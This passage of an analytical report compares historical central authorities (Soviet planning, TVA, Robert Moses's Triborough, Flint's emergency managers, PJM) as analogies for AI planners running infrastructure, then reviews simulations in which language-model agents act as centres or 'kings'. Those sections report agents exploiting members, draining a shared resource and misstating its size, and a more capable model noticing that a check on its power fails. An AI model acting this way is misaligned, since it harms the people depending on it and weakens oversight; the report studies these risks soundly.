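Besides its cost, computerized planning faced opposition within the government. The military had blocked an earlier network proposal in 1959 because it did not want to share information with civilian planners. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) describes how bureaucrats at every level resisted computerized planning because it threatened the existing hierarchy. Officials delayed it with repeated reviews and reorganizations. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw OGAS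 as a threat to his ministry because a rival agency, the Central Statistical Administration, would oversee the network. On 1 October 1970 Glushkov asked the Politburo to fund OGAS, but it refused. The next year's party congress endorsed only an expansion of local information systems.

Even with the money, the network would have been hard to build. In 1968 Lithuania had nine computers. The institute in Moscow that was supposed to design computerized management for the whole economy got its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a high school. Organizations that had computers did not want to share them. Faster communication also would not have made reports more honest, since people could still pad the requests they sent by terminal.

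Some of the most effective opponents of OGAS were central officials protecting their own authority, so stopping the network left the old hierarchy in place. In *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, Peters (2012) argues that cybernetics, the science of control and communication that Glushkov drew on, began in the Soviet Union as a reform movement and ended up reaffirming the party's centralized vision.

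Chile tried a different arrangement, Project Cybersyn, between 1971 and 1973 under its socialist president, Salvador Allende. Telex machines sent production figures from state-run enterprises to a computer in Santiago, where software checked indicators such as supplies of raw materials and absences from work. The software alerted workers when something looked wrong and notified the government only when a figure fell well outside its acceptable range, so factories handled ordinary problems themselves. But whoever sets the ranges decides how much stays local. If 1,000 daily readings each have a 1% chance of falling outside their range, the government receives about ten alerts a day. Narrower ranges could raise that to hundreds without any change in the network. A military coup ended the project before anyone could learn how it would work over many years.

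### How well the analogy holds

Step 4 of the argument requires that optimization leads to central control, and the Soviet record is weak evidence for that. Gregory's *The Dictator's Orders* describes a command economy that grew by trial and error, without a theoretical blueprint. Party rule and the drive to industrialize came first, and the leadership later rejected much of what its optimizers offered. Kantorovich's method would even have let the centre give up some decisions. But nobody gave an optimizer authority over the economy, so the record can't show what one would have done with it.

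The Soviet record is more relevant to step 3, on whether a central planner can use control well, although software removes some of the Soviet difficulties. The Politburo made between 2,300 and 3,500 recorded decisions a year in the 1930s, including some about the price of vegetables in Moscow. An AI planner running a power grid could make that many in seconds. Soviet factory managers also exaggerated what they needed and hid what they could produce, a problem the AI planner wouldn't have with equipment such as circuit breakers.

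Yet Soviet subordinates' disobedience was often useful. Factories bartered for missing supplies, once with a suitcase full of cigarettes, because the plan's mistakes would otherwise have stopped production. Software that carries out every order exactly would eliminate these workarounds along with the false reports. An AI planner with accurate data would benefit from that, but one with bad data could do more damage than a Soviet ministry that made the same mistake.

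People would still supply much of a grid planner's information, and the ratchet could affect them more than it affected Soviet managers. A planner that learns to set each utility's repair deadlines from its past performance would tighten them after fast repairs, even if nobody intended it to. Basing the deadlines on other utilities' records would give each crew less reason to hold back, unless the utilities agreed to slow down together. A planner trained on past equipment requests could also repeat the mistake with the vehicles by assuming that users did not need what they had stopped requesting.

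Control can also move to the centre because subordinates want to avoid blame. Soviet officials passed even trivial questions upwards, since a superior could overrule or punish them for any decision. In September 1933 Stalin told his colleagues to stop sending him papers and decide for themselves, but a few weeks later he berated them for departing from his proposed distribution of tractors. Engineers who cause an outage by overriding an AI planner will have to explain why they did so, but they can blame the software if they accept a bad recommendation. They may therefore hand decisions to the planner even when it has not requested them.

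Returning decisions to the factories was difficult too. Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who ran Soviet heavy industry, came to believe that factories should arrange their own supplies, and at the end of 1932 he suddenly cancelled the central equipment plans for iron, steel, coal and oil. Buyers tried to place vastly inflated orders. Suppliers had no instructions for rationing their output and faced criminal charges if they refused an order. In the spring of 1933 the Politburo forced out the most radical reformers, and the chaos seemed to justify Stalin's doubts. But Ordzhonikidze had freed the factories without first giving them firm budgets or prices that reflected scarcity. A town utility that regained control without the staff or contracts to use it could fail for similar reasons.

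## Four American cases of authority over infrastructure

American public bodies have run power, roads and water in a country with courts, elections and private rivals. Their history is a better guide to what might restrain an AI planner at a utility than the history of Soviet planners, who answered to a single party that could not be overruled in court or voted out. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) had a very broad mandate, while New York's Triborough authority began with a mandate to build one bridge. In Flint, Michigan, state-appointed managers with a financial goal could overrule elected officials. PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, tells more than a thousand generators how much to produce but owns none of them.

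### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to develop a whole river basin. The long title of the *Tennessee Valley Authority Act* lists navigation, flood control, reforestation, the use of poor farmland, agricultural and industrial development, and national defence. Congress also let the agency take land by compulsory purchase for dams and transmission lines. As the energy lawyer Neuburger (2024) explains in *Power and Politics in the Tennessee Valley*, electricity was a minor part of the act, and TVA could sell only the power that its own operations did not need.

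In February 1935 a federal judge ruled that TVA's growing electricity business was unlawful because it had no substantial connection with navigation or defence. That August, Congress amended the TVA Act, directing TVA to run its dams primarily for navigation and flood control, but also, in the words of the U.S. Code, to generate electricity "to avoid the waste of water power". Although electricity was still officially a by-product, TVA could now justify selling as much of it as its dams could produce.

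In 1929 fewer than 1% of the valley's farms had electricity. Four private companies, owned by two national holding companies, served the area. TVA bought their power stations and transmission lines, built many more, and lent towns and farmers' cooperatives the money to buy the local wires. Each new local utility then contracted to buy all its electricity from TVA for twenty years. In the largest deal, in 1939, one of the holding companies sold its Tennessee properties to TVA, 24 municipalities and 11 cooperatives for $78.6 million. TVA's capacity grew from 837 megawatts in 1942, with ten dams, to about 18,000 megawatts in 1966, with 47 dams and 11 coal plants.

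The broad mandate does not explain all of this growth. Another federal agency was helping to bring power lines to farms in the rest of the country, and the war effort took about three quarters of TVA's output by 1945. Ownership of the wires also became more local, because the valley's towns had mostly depended on private holding companies and now owned their own. But TVA set both the prices the towns paid and the prices they charged their customers, and no regulator reviewed either.

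TVA's leaders said they worked through the "grass roots", meaning local organizations. The sociologist Philip Selznick examined this claim in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) and described a process he called co-optation, in which an organization protects itself by bringing outsiders into its decision-making. Local voluntary groups shared the burdens of power "rather than power itself", in Selznick's phrase (quoted by Loyola University Chicago). They helped carry out TVA's programmes and so shared responsibility for them, but had little say in what the programmes were.

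The region's agricultural colleges did much better. TVA relied on them to distribute its fertilizer and advise farmers, and they gained real influence in return. With their allies, mostly better-off farmers, they persuaded TVA to buy less shoreline for public use and to keep rival federal farm agencies at a distance. TVA gave up some authority in farming, where it needed allies, but kept tight control of electricity. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the same years, puts more weight on conflict and domination. Some people had no influence at all. Nearly 3,000 families had to leave their homes for the reservoir behind Norris Dam, TVA's first, and some of them remained poor and segregated after resettlement.

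TVA also narrowed its own mandate. In 1959 it spent $186.7 million on operating its power system and $28.7 million on everything else, according to figures in Wildavsky's *TVA and Power Politics* (1961). Power came to dominate the rest of the mandate because electricity, unlike reforestation, brought in revenue that could pay for its own growth.

### A fence around TVA

By the 1950s neighbouring power companies feared that TVA would expand into their territory with taxpayers' money, and President Eisenhower did not see why the whole country should pay for cheap power in one region. Wildavsky describes an impasse in which TVA no longer had enough support in Congress to be sure of money for new plants, but its opponents could not get it sold to private investors. In 1959 Congress reached a compromise under which TVA's power business would receive no more public money but could borrow up to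 $750 million by selling bonds, repaid from electricity sales. In exchange, TVA could not expand beyond the area where it had been the main supplier on 1 July 1957. The U.S. Code allows small exceptions of up to 500 square miles in any one state.

People soon disagreed about where this "fence" ran. In two small Tennessee towns, a private company, Kentucky Utilities, had supplied 94% of the electricity in 1957 and TVA 6%. Kentucky Utilities charged about two and a half times as much as TVA, so the towns built their own system and connected it to TVA. Kentucky Utilities sued. More than eight months after the suit began, and three weeks before the trial, TVA's board decided that the relevant "area" was the whole county, where TVA had supplied 62%. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court accepted this decision as reasonable. Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that an orderly legal system does not leave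 a party to enforce the limits on its own discretion.

Despite this ruling, the fence has largely held. Neuburger argues that the fence also gave TVA a reason to tighten its control over the customers inside it. TVA could not look for new buyers, and it had growing debts to repay. In 1966 it began planning what became a programme of 17 nuclear reactors, assuming that demand would keep rising quickly. Demand fell short in the 1970s, construction went over budget, and TVA abandoned most of the reactors. Its debt peaked at $27.4 billion in 1997.

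TVA's contracts with local utilities became harder to leave over the same period. From about 1960, a utility could leave by giving four years' notice once ten years had passed. In 1989 TVA offered utilities discounts for their industrial customers if the utilities accepted ten years' notice, and in 2019 it offered 3.1% off most wholesale charges to those that accepted twenty. The 2019 contract automatically extends by a year every year, and a utility that gives notice gradually loses the discount. Of TVA's 153 local utilities, 147 signed it.

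A utility deep inside the territory has few alternatives, because TVA refuses to carry other suppliers' electricity to customers within the fence. Four utilities asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in 2021 to make TVA carry that electricity, and lost. A few utilities near the edge of the territory can still bargain, because they could connect to a neighbouring grid. Memphis, for example, kept a contract it can end with five years' notice.

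Neuburger's explanation fits the order of events, but TVA did not always prefer to keep its customers captive. *Unchain TVA, Pleads Cromwell* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 1995) reported that TVA's chairman, Craven Crowell, wanted the fence removed so that TVA could compete elsewhere. By 2000 TVA had endorsed a plan that would let it sell outside the fence, let other suppliers sell inside it, and let local utilities leave with three years' notice. Congress did not pass the plan. TVA's support for these changes suggests that it wanted secure revenue and would have accepted either more territory or more captive customers to get it.

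### Triborough and Robert Moses

In 1933 New York's legislature created the Triborough Bridge Authority to build and run a single set of bridges joining Manhattan, Queens and the Bronx. The authority was to sell bonds, repay them from tolls, and then close, leaving the city with a toll-free bridge. Robert Moses, who already ran the city's parks, became its chairman in 1936, the year the bridge opened. *The Power Broker* (1974), Robert Caro's biography of Moses, is the standard history of what he did next.

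Drivers paid far more in tolls than forecast. In 1937 Moses drafted amendments to the authority's law that let it replace old bonds with new ones and use the money for further projects. The authority would not have to close as long as it had bonds outstanding. According to Caro, the legislators who passed the amendments did not understand how much they were giving away.

Suppose a bridge earns $5 million a year after running costs, and its authority owes $60 million at 4% interest. The authority will clear the debt in the seventeenth year and, under the original plan, close. After ten years it still owes about $29 million. If it then borrows $31 million for a second crossing, it will owe $60 million again and can expect to last about seventeen more years, even if the new crossing earns nothing.

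Moses also wrote the authority's powers, including its control of tolls, into its contracts with bondholders. The US Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts, so a legislature that took those powers back risked losing in court. New York and New Jersey later lost a similar case over the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey. They had promised its bondholders in 1962 that they would limit its spending on passenger railways, and in 1974 they repealed the promise. The Supreme Court ruled in 1977 that the repeal was unconstitutional.

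Triborough merged with the city's other toll authorities between 1940 and 1946, and by 1964 it operated seven bridges and two tunnels. Its influence extended well beyond these crossings because city governments were short of money, while Moses had a surplus, a staff of engineers and plans ready to build. At one point he held twelve public posts, including ones that oversaw parks, slum clearance and the city's dealings with Washington over construction money. Caro estimates that his highways forced about 250,000 people from their homes.

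Triborough's own legal powers do not account for most of that figure, because Moses built many of the highways with city, state and federal money, using authority from his other posts. *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (2007), edited by Hilary Ballon and Kenneth Jackson, also points out that other American cities built highways through poor neighbourhoods in the same years without anyone like Moses. Triborough gave him an income and an organization that no mayor could take away, which made him hard to refuse or dismiss.

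Even so, outsiders stopped him twice. In 1939 he wanted to build a huge bridge from Brooklyn to the tip of Manhattan. Bridges over navigable water needed approval from the federal War Department, which refused, saying that an enemy could destroy the bridge and block the route to the navy's shipyard. The city got a tunnel instead. In 1968 Governor Nelson Rockefeller merged Triborough into a new regional transport agency. Chase Manhattan Bank, the bondholders' trustee, had sued to prevent the merger. The bank, whose president was the governor's brother David, settled in return for a slightly higher interest rate on the bonds. Moses lost his position, and Triborough's surplus has since helped to pay for subways, buses and commuter trains.

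Triborough is good evidence that a narrow purpose is not enough to stop an authority from expanding. Its founding law limited what it could build and, at first, how long it could last. But the law did not cap its revenue, and once Moses removed the end date, the surplus gave him a reason to keep finding new projects and the money to build them.

### Flint's emergency managers

Michigan lets the state take over a city that cannot pay its bills. Voters rejected a strong version of this law in November 2012. Weeks later the legislature passed a replacement, Public Act 436, and attached spending to it, which protected it from a referendum under the state's constitution. An emergency manager under this act has the powers of both the mayor and the city council. The manager can cancel contracts, sell property and set budgets, and answers to the governor and the state treasurer.

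The act requires the manager to repair the city's finances and also to secure the services essential to public health and safety, which is a broader goal than the act's reputation suggests. But the state appointed the manager because of the city's finances, and it tracked them with budgets, deadlines and regular reports. No comparable system tracked whether the manager's decisions were making the water unsafe.

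Flint had bought treated water from Detroit since 1967, and the price kept rising. In March 2013 the city council voted 7–1 to join a new pipeline from Lake Huron, which would take about three years to build. Ed Kurtz, the emergency manager at the time, and the state treasurer both approved the move. Detroit then gave a year's notice that it would end its contract, though it remained willing to sell water to Flint afterwards. In June 2013 Kurtz hired engineers to prepare the city's old treatment plant to use water from the Flint River until the pipeline was ready. Darnell Earley, who became emergency manager in autumn 2013, completed the switch to river water on 25 April 2014.

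The river water was more corrosive than Detroit's, and the plant did not add the chemicals that stop pipes from corroding. Lead entered the drinking water of nearly 100,000 people. Mona Hanna-Attisha and colleagues (2016) found that the share of young children with raised levels of lead in their blood rose from 2.4% to 4.9%. Legionnaires' disease killed at least 12 people in the area in 2014 and 2015, and researchers have linked the outbreak to the change in water supply.

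Officials bitterly disputed who had chosen the river. Earley said he had carried out a plan that predated him and had the support of the city's elected leaders. The mayor did press the button that shut off Detroit's water, but the council had voted for the pipeline and never for the river. The Flint Water Advisory Task Force, which the governor appointed, concluded in its final report in March 2016 that emergency managers, not elected officials, had decided to use the river. It placed primary responsibility for the contamination on Michigan's Department of Environmental Quality, whose staff had wrongly told the city that it could test the water for a year before treating it for corrosion. The task force also criticized the governor's office, the state health department and the federal Environmental Protection Agency. Prosecutors charged several officials, including Earley, but the cases collapsed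 on procedural grounds, so no trial established what each of them had known.

The emergency manager's power to override the city council mattered most after Flint changed its water supply. In October 2014 General Motors stopped using the water at its Flint engine plant because it was corroding parts. In January 2015 Detroit offered to reconnect the city and waive a $4 million fee, and in March the council voted 7–1 to go back. Jerry Ambrose, by then the emergency manager, refused, saying that Detroit's water would cost over $12 million more a year. A month later the governor declared the financial emergency over. The managers had achieved the financial goal they were appointed to meet, but residents were still drinking the water.

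This ended only after outsiders presented their own data. Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, tested water that residents had collected from their taps, and Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician, used hospital blood tests. State officials at first dismissed both sets of results. The city returned to Detroit's water in October 2015, and the state and other defendants later agreed to pay $626 million to residents.

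Emergency managers had much less time than Moses to build an empire, and there is no sign that they wanted one. Flint is closer to the road example, in which the planner ignores the value of drivers' choices. The managers had a goal that gave no credit for local consent, an incomplete measure of health, and the power to overrule the people who noticed the problem first. The regulator's error could have caused the same contamination under an elected council. The managers' authority had a clearer effect on how long the contamination lasted, because the council voted in March 2015 to return but could not act on its vote.

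### PJM and central dispatch

PJM began in 1927 as an agreement between three utilities in Pennsylvania and New Jersey to share power stations. It became independent of its members in 1997, a year after FERC ordered private utilities to carry other suppliers' electricity on the same terms as their own. It now coordinates the grid for more than 65 million people in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia.

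PJM's members own the equipment, and PJM's job is to keep supply and demand in balance. Power station owners submit offers stating how much they can produce and at what price. PJM's software finds the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading any line, and sends out new instructions about every five minutes.

Suppose town A needs 50 megawatts and has a large plant that produces electricity for $20 per megawatt-hour. Town B needs 100 megawatts and has a plant that produces it for $50 per megawatt-hour. If each town supplied itself, the total cost would be $6,000 an hour. A line between them can carry 60 megawatts, so PJM has A's plant produce 110 and B's plant 40, which lowers the total cost to $4,200 an hour. It sets the price in each town at the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there, which is $20 in A and $50 in B.

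Buyers pay $6,000 at these prices and the plants receive $4,200. The remaining $1,800 goes to utilities and traders who hold financial rights tied to the line, and PJM keeps none of it. PJM pays for its staff and computers through fees that FERC must approve. It therefore has no equivalent of Moses's toll surplus, though far more money passes through its markets than passed through his toll booths.

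PJM also cannot apply its rules until FERC accepts them. PJM is run by a board whose members have no financial ties to the participants. The participants vote on many changes, and an outside monitor reports on the markets. The monitor was originally a unit inside PJM. In 2007 its head told FERC that management had interfered with his work, and a settlement made the unit fully independent by moving it into a separate company.

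Central dispatch has had measurable benefits. Erin Mansur and Matthew White (2012) studied a group of Midwestern utilities that joined PJM in October 2004 and found that the gains in efficiency far exceeded the cost of the change. In PJM's case, the gain from coordination did lead to central control, as the argument predicts. But PJM is a counterexample to the further claim that whoever has this control will use it to take over everything else. After almost three decades as an independent operator, PJM still does not own power stations, set household bills or decide which kinds of plant a state should allow.

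PJM's reach has nevertheless grown. FERC overcame resistance in Virginia to let a large utility, AEP, join in 2004. Since 2007 PJM has also held auctions that pay power stations to be available in future years, and these have narrowed what states can do. Maryland tried to guarantee a new plant a different income from what the auction would pay, but the Supreme Court struck down the scheme in 2016 because it intruded on federal regulation of the wholesale market.

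The total cost of the auctions rose from $2.2 billion one year to $14.7 billion the next, in the auction held in July 2024, partly because data centres were raising forecasts of demand. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to FERC, PJM agreed to cap prices in the next two auctions, and FERC approved the cap in April 2025. Customers had no such quick remedy for the $14.7 billion, but an elected official from one of 13 states had obtained a rule change within four months of complaining. Members can also leave a grid operator, as two Ohio utilities did when they moved to PJM from a neighbouring one in 2011 and 2012. A TVA customer would now have to wait twenty years to leave.

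### Comparing the four

| | Breadth of goal | Independent revenue | Power to override | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVA | Very broad in law, mostly electricity in practice | Electricity sales and, since 1959, its own bonds | Compulsory purchase; sets local utilities' contract terms and prices | Congress and limited review by courts; no regulator approves its rates |
| Triborough | Narrow at first, widened in 1937 | Tolls and bonds | Modest in law, large in practice through money and Moses's other posts | Federal approval of some bridges; little control by the city |
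| Flint's managers | Mainly financial, with health and safety in the law | None | Almost total within the city | State officials, who had also appointed the managers |
| PJM | Narrow | None; FERC approves its fees | Strong over dispatch, weak elsewhere | FERC, courts, members, states and a market monitor |

The breadth of a body's goal predicts these outcomes poorly. Three of the four bodies started with fairly narrow goals, and those three include the one with the worst outcome and the one that planned with the most restraint. Independent revenue seems to matter more than breadth for how long control lasts and how far it spreads, since TVA and Triborough both had it and both grew for decades. In Flint, the lack of review from outside the state's chain of command looks more important, because the managers had no independent revenue and still did great harm within eighteen months.

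TVA and PJM are the closest comparison, because both balance a large grid centrally. TVA also sells the electricity, so it loses revenue it needs to repay its debts when a customer leaves. PJM gains nothing if one power station wins business from another. Separating the planner from ownership may therefore remove a motive for control as well as a means of exercising it. But the regions also differed in other ways, as PJM developed among large private utilities and established state regulators, while TVA began in a poor rural valley where most farms had no electricity supplier.

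These patterns are suggestive at best. Even if each of the four factors could only be present or absent, four cases could cover at most four of the sixteen possible combinations. The cases are also famous partly because of how they turned out. The United States has nearly 40,000 special-purpose local districts, many of which run water or power systems, but few are well known. Four cases cannot show how often a body with Triborough's powers behaves as Triborough did, or whether TVA would have expanded less under a narrower law.

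The motives in these cases were also human. Moses wanted to build and to keep his position, TVA's managers had debts and jobs to protect, and Flint's managers answered to people who wanted a balanced budget. An AI planner might have none of these motives, but the company or ministry in charge of it probably would, and could use the planner to act on them much faster. TVA took thirty years to move its customers from four years' notice to twenty, and courts, journalists and members of Congress could follow each step. A utility could give a planner access to forty control rooms in an afternoon.

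## Simulations that compare one centre with many

In a simulation, a researcher can keep the network the same and change only who makes the decisions. Nobody can do this with a real event, for example by rerunning the Flint crisis with the elected council in charge to find out how much sooner the city would have changed its water. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how the researcher programs each arrangement. Most recent simulations use AI agents, which are language models that read a description of their situation and reply with a decision. Their results also depend on the goals the researcher gives the agents.

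### A planner that beat two markets

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares three systems for running a synthetic economy with 150 sectors. In the first, a central planner observes consumer demand with an error of about 3% and calculates how much each sector must make, including what other sectors will use up. This extends the Soviet calculation for steel and coal to 150 goods. In the second, an ordinary market, 140 firms adjust their output and prices over ten rounds. The third, a "meta-market", works in the same way but has steadier prices and more protection against shortages.

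A scoring function then adds up eleven kinds of loss, such as unmet demand, inequality, corruption, rights violations and administrative cost. People disagree about how much each kind matters, so the benchmark repeats the scoring with 25 sets of weights. Over ten economies, the planner's mean loss was 0.1018, compared with 0.2679 for the meta-market and 0.3072 for the ordinary market. The planner beat the meta-market in every economy under every set of weights. A search for conditions that would make the planner lose, such as cyberattacks or bad data, found none, but it ran for only 18 steps for each type of economy.

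Fernández Salguero then gives several reasons not to trust this result. The planner and the market's firms are in effect running different economies, because only the planner uses the production matrix, a table of how much of each good goes into making every other good. The firms never buy inputs, which makes their job easier in one respect but also leaves them unable to respond when a supplier's supplier runs short.

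Many sectors also have no firm. The program assigns each of the 140 firms to one of 150 sectors at random, so the chance that a given sector gets none is (149/150)¹⁴⁰, or about 39%. In a representative economy, 61 sectors (41%) had no firm, and no firm can enter them later under the rules. The planner sets a supply target for every sector, including those with no firm. It also won in all 100 further simulated economies, but those came from the same program and had the same gaps.

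The planner also follows a rule that raises supplies of essential goods to at least 94% of demand where capacity allows, and the scoring function penalizes shortages of the same goods. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8% of essential demand unmet and the ordinary market left 78%. The market had no strategic reserves, rationing or emergency purchasing, all of which real economies combine with markets. The experiment therefore tests the effect of having a priority rule more than the effect of who applies it. The planner also receives an average of the local information that Hayek thought a central board could not collect.

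The program also sets the planner's rights violations to zero instead of calculating them. This flaw is especially serious for a question about power, because the harms of central control should appear in this part of the score. Fernández Salguero suggests that a better version would track surveillance, discriminatory rationing, seizure of property without review, and refusal of appeals. Currently, a planner that took over all 150 sectors by force would get the same rights score as one that asked each of them for permission. The road planner's score had a similar gap, because it left out drivers' freedom to choose.

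Replacing the zero with a realistic figure might not change the ranking. If rights violations were scored from 0 to 1 and carried an eighth of the total weight, the worst possible record would add 0.125 to the planner's loss. That would bring it to about 0.23, still lower than either market's. Fernández Salguero points out that any weighted sum lets enough extra output make up for violated rights, and proposes ruling out arrangements that cross a constitutional limit before comparing the rest.

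The benchmark is good evidence about computing power. Solving the equations for a network of 2,600 sectors took less than a hundredth of a second, so Lange was right that arithmetic would stop being the obstacle.

### How large a group can hold its centre to account

The benchmark's planner has no interests of its own. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, study centres that do. In their model, an agent can run its own affairs or join a group whose centre decides for it, rather as a town might run its own control room or share one with its neighbours. The model has these rules:

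- Each group pays a fee of 1 per round, which its members, including the centre, split equally. An agent on its own pays the whole fee.
- Giving up control costs each ordinary member 0.6 per round.
- The centre can exploit any member, which transfers 0.4 per round from that member to the centre.
- Members are locked in for five rounds at a time. Exploited members then leave.
- After each round, the game continues with probability 0.99.

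An agent on its own pays 1, while a member of a group of size m pays 1/m plus 0.6. A group is worth joining only if 1/m is no more than 0.4, which means it needs at least three members.

The centre's incentive to exploit members sets the upper limit. Exploiting one member for five rounds earns the centre 0.4 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴), or about 1.96. When that member leaves, the centre's share of the fee rises from 1/m to 1/(m − 1), an increase of 1/(m(m − 1)) per round. The game should last about another 95 rounds after the lock-in ends, so the centre loses about 95.1/(m(m − 1)) from the departure.

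| Group size | Gain from exploiting one member | Cost of losing that member |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.96 | 15.85 |
| 7 | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 1.96 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 1.96 | 0.11 |

The threat that members will leave restrains the centre in groups of up to seven, but not in larger ones. In a single group of 30, the centre gains about 18 times as much from exploiting a member as it loses. Dividing all 30 agents into groups of three to seven requires between five and ten groups, each with its own centre.

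Seven is not a recommended size for a power pool, because these limits depend on numbers that the researchers chose. The direction of the effects is more useful. Exit protects groups of up to 16 if members can leave after every round, but groups of only three if they are locked in for 20 rounds. Most of TVA's customers now have contracts that take twenty years to leave, which in this model weakens their main defence. If exploited members can never leave, exit protects no group, and a local utility deep inside TVA's fence is close to that position.

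The members' ability to leave is also the only restraint on the centre in the model. PJM coordinates far more than seven members without obviously exploiting them, but it has a federal regulator, an outside monitor and no profits to keep. The result is best read as a warning about large centres that lack such checks.

### What thirty agents did

The derivation assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues dropped that assumption in their simulations, where centres could recruit new members and former members could sometimes return. They used 30 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and told each one to maximize its own total payoff. Five simulations began with one centre in charge of all 30 agents, and five began with every agent independent and free to volunteer as a centre. Each simulation had 20 periods of five rounds.

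| | Began with one centre | Began with independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of 3 to 7 | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Agents' time spent in groups of that size | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Members' time under exploitation, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from grouping | 104.4% | 91.9% |

The researchers call a period polycentric if it meets the condition in the first row. This condition is easy to meet, because a period can satisfy it even when most agents are on their own or in one oversized group. Groups grew to as many as 14 members, lost the members they exploited, and formed again. No simulation settled into the stable pattern of five to ten groups that the theory allows.

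The gains in the last row are what agents saved compared with each paying the full fee alone. A share above 100% means the centres took more than the total gain, leaving ordinary members worse off, as a group, than if nobody had joined anything. Members did somewhat better in the simulations that began without a centre. This is weak evidence that the starting arrangement has lasting effects, because there were only five pairs of simulations.

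The models were told to maximize their own payoff, so the exploitation rates are a poor guide to how language models behave when nobody asks them to be selfish. The rates do show how easily the threat of members leaving can fail to prevent exploitation. Even in groups of three to seven, where the theory predicts no exploitation, Luna began exploiting someone in 21% of its decisions. Part of the explanation is that members who leave can be replaced. If half of all departures brought in a permanent replacement, the expected loss from a departure would halve, and the largest group that the threat of leaving could protect would fall from seven to five.

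The researchers also gave GPT-6 Sol, a more capable model, 1,988 situations in which Luna had made a decision, without telling it what Luna had chosen. Sol began new exploitation in 41.8% of them and Luna in 31.8%. The two models were almost equally willing to become centres, at 99% and 97%, so this willingness was a poor guide to how a model would act as a centre.

In the 440 cases where only Sol chose to exploit, Luna mostly wrote about the higher fees it would pay after members left, while Sol mostly wrote that other agents would replace those members. A model's written explanation may not be the real reason for its decision. But Sol's reasoning fits the rules of the simulation better than the theory's assumption does, and a more capable planner may be quicker to notice when a check on its power doesn't work.

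### Several centres that behave alike

A network with many centres can still behave as if it had one. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish structural polycentricity, which is how many centres hold authority, from behavioural diversity, which is whether those centres make different choices in the same situation. For example, forty utilities might each keep a control room but license the same AI model. If the vendor retrained that model, all forty would change their behaviour at once.

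Suppose each of five centres has a 10% chance of misreading a storm forecast. All five will misread the same forecast once in 100,000 storms if their errors are independent, but once in ten storms if they run the same model and always make the same error. The average number of errors per storm is 0.5 in both cases, so a utility that counted each centre's errors separately would not see the difference.

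Leaving a centre also helps members less when the centres behave alike. A member who leaves one centre because it exploits them gains nothing if the next centre reasons the same way, so members have less choice than the number of centres suggests.

The study did not test whether centres running the same model make the same decisions, but it reports that two models, Luna and Sol, agreed on whether to exploit in 66% of the situations they both faced. If each had chosen at random while exploiting at the same overall rate, they would have agreed about 53% of the time. Some of the extra agreement would be expected from any two sensible players, since exploitation was more profitable in some situations than in others.

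### Limiting what the strongest agent can take

The centres in that study had to attract members. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) instead gives one agent more power from the start and examines what happens to a shared resource. The design follows a 2011 laboratory experiment with human participants by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker. Ostrom was known for field studies of communities that manage such resources themselves.

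Four agents share a pool worth $120. In each of 12 rounds they decide how much to take, and whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120. Together they can therefore take $60 from a full pool every round without shrinking it. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses permanently. An agent earns a third of each dollar it takes and a quarter of each dollar the group leaves. Borah ran four versions of the game, five times each, with eleven language models. The results below are totals across the models.

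| Version | Powers of the leading agent | Runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equals | None | 52 of 55 |
| Boss | Moves last and sees what others took, but can take only $30, like everyone else | 36 of 55 |
| King | Moves last and can take everything that remains | 15 of 55 |
| King who announces the pool's size | As above, and can misstate the size to the others | 7 of 55 |

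The boss and king setups differ in one rule, how much the leader may take. With OpenAI's GPT-5, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in every run under a boss, but an average of 3.8 rounds under a king. The cap on the boss could have this effect without changing the model's goal or reasoning. This supports limiting the means available to a grid planner, for example by setting a maximum number of customers it can disconnect in an hour.

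A cap did not keep the pool going for every model. Under a boss, GPT-4o mini never sustained the pool for 12 rounds, although it always had among equals. It answered every test question about sustainable amounts correctly, so poor arithmetic did not cause the failure. When Borah replaced the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two models, the results hardly changed, so those words did not cause the collapse either.

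Kings who could misstate the size of the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds across the six models in the main analysis. They had been explicitly told that the announcement need not be true, so this was closer to a permitted move in a game than to deceiving an overseer. The lies had no detectable effect on how long the pool lasted beyond the effect of the king's other powers, but the king ended up with more of the pool. An infrastructure planner that controls both the equipment and the outage figures would have a similar advantage.

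GPT-4o, one of the most restrained kings, took around $15 a round until the last, when it took about $75. Its stated reason was that sustainability no longer mattered because the game was ending. This complicates the case for time-limited mandates. An end date gives a planner less reason to seek control, but if its goal ends on the same date, it has no reason to leave the equipment in good condition. A utility could avoid this by letting the planner's authority expire but still scoring it on what happens afterwards.

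The king's motive is the main obstacle to applying the game to infrastructure. A dollar left in the pool earns the four agents a dollar between them, while a dollar taken earns one agent 33 cents, so a king who wanted the highest total payoff would take nothing. The collapses therefore show what can happen when an agent with a private stake has unchecked power. Such an agent resembles a profit-seeking owner of the planner more than a planner told to keep outages low.

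### Rules that the agents write themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents make the rules, whereas Borah decided who would be king in the commons game. Five agents share a fishery, and each needs seven units of fish per round. They can propose laws as short computer programs. A checker tests each law, and the group then passes or rejects it by majority vote. Laws can limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents, or expel a member. In each condition, Rehm ran eight language models five times each, for a total of 40 runs.

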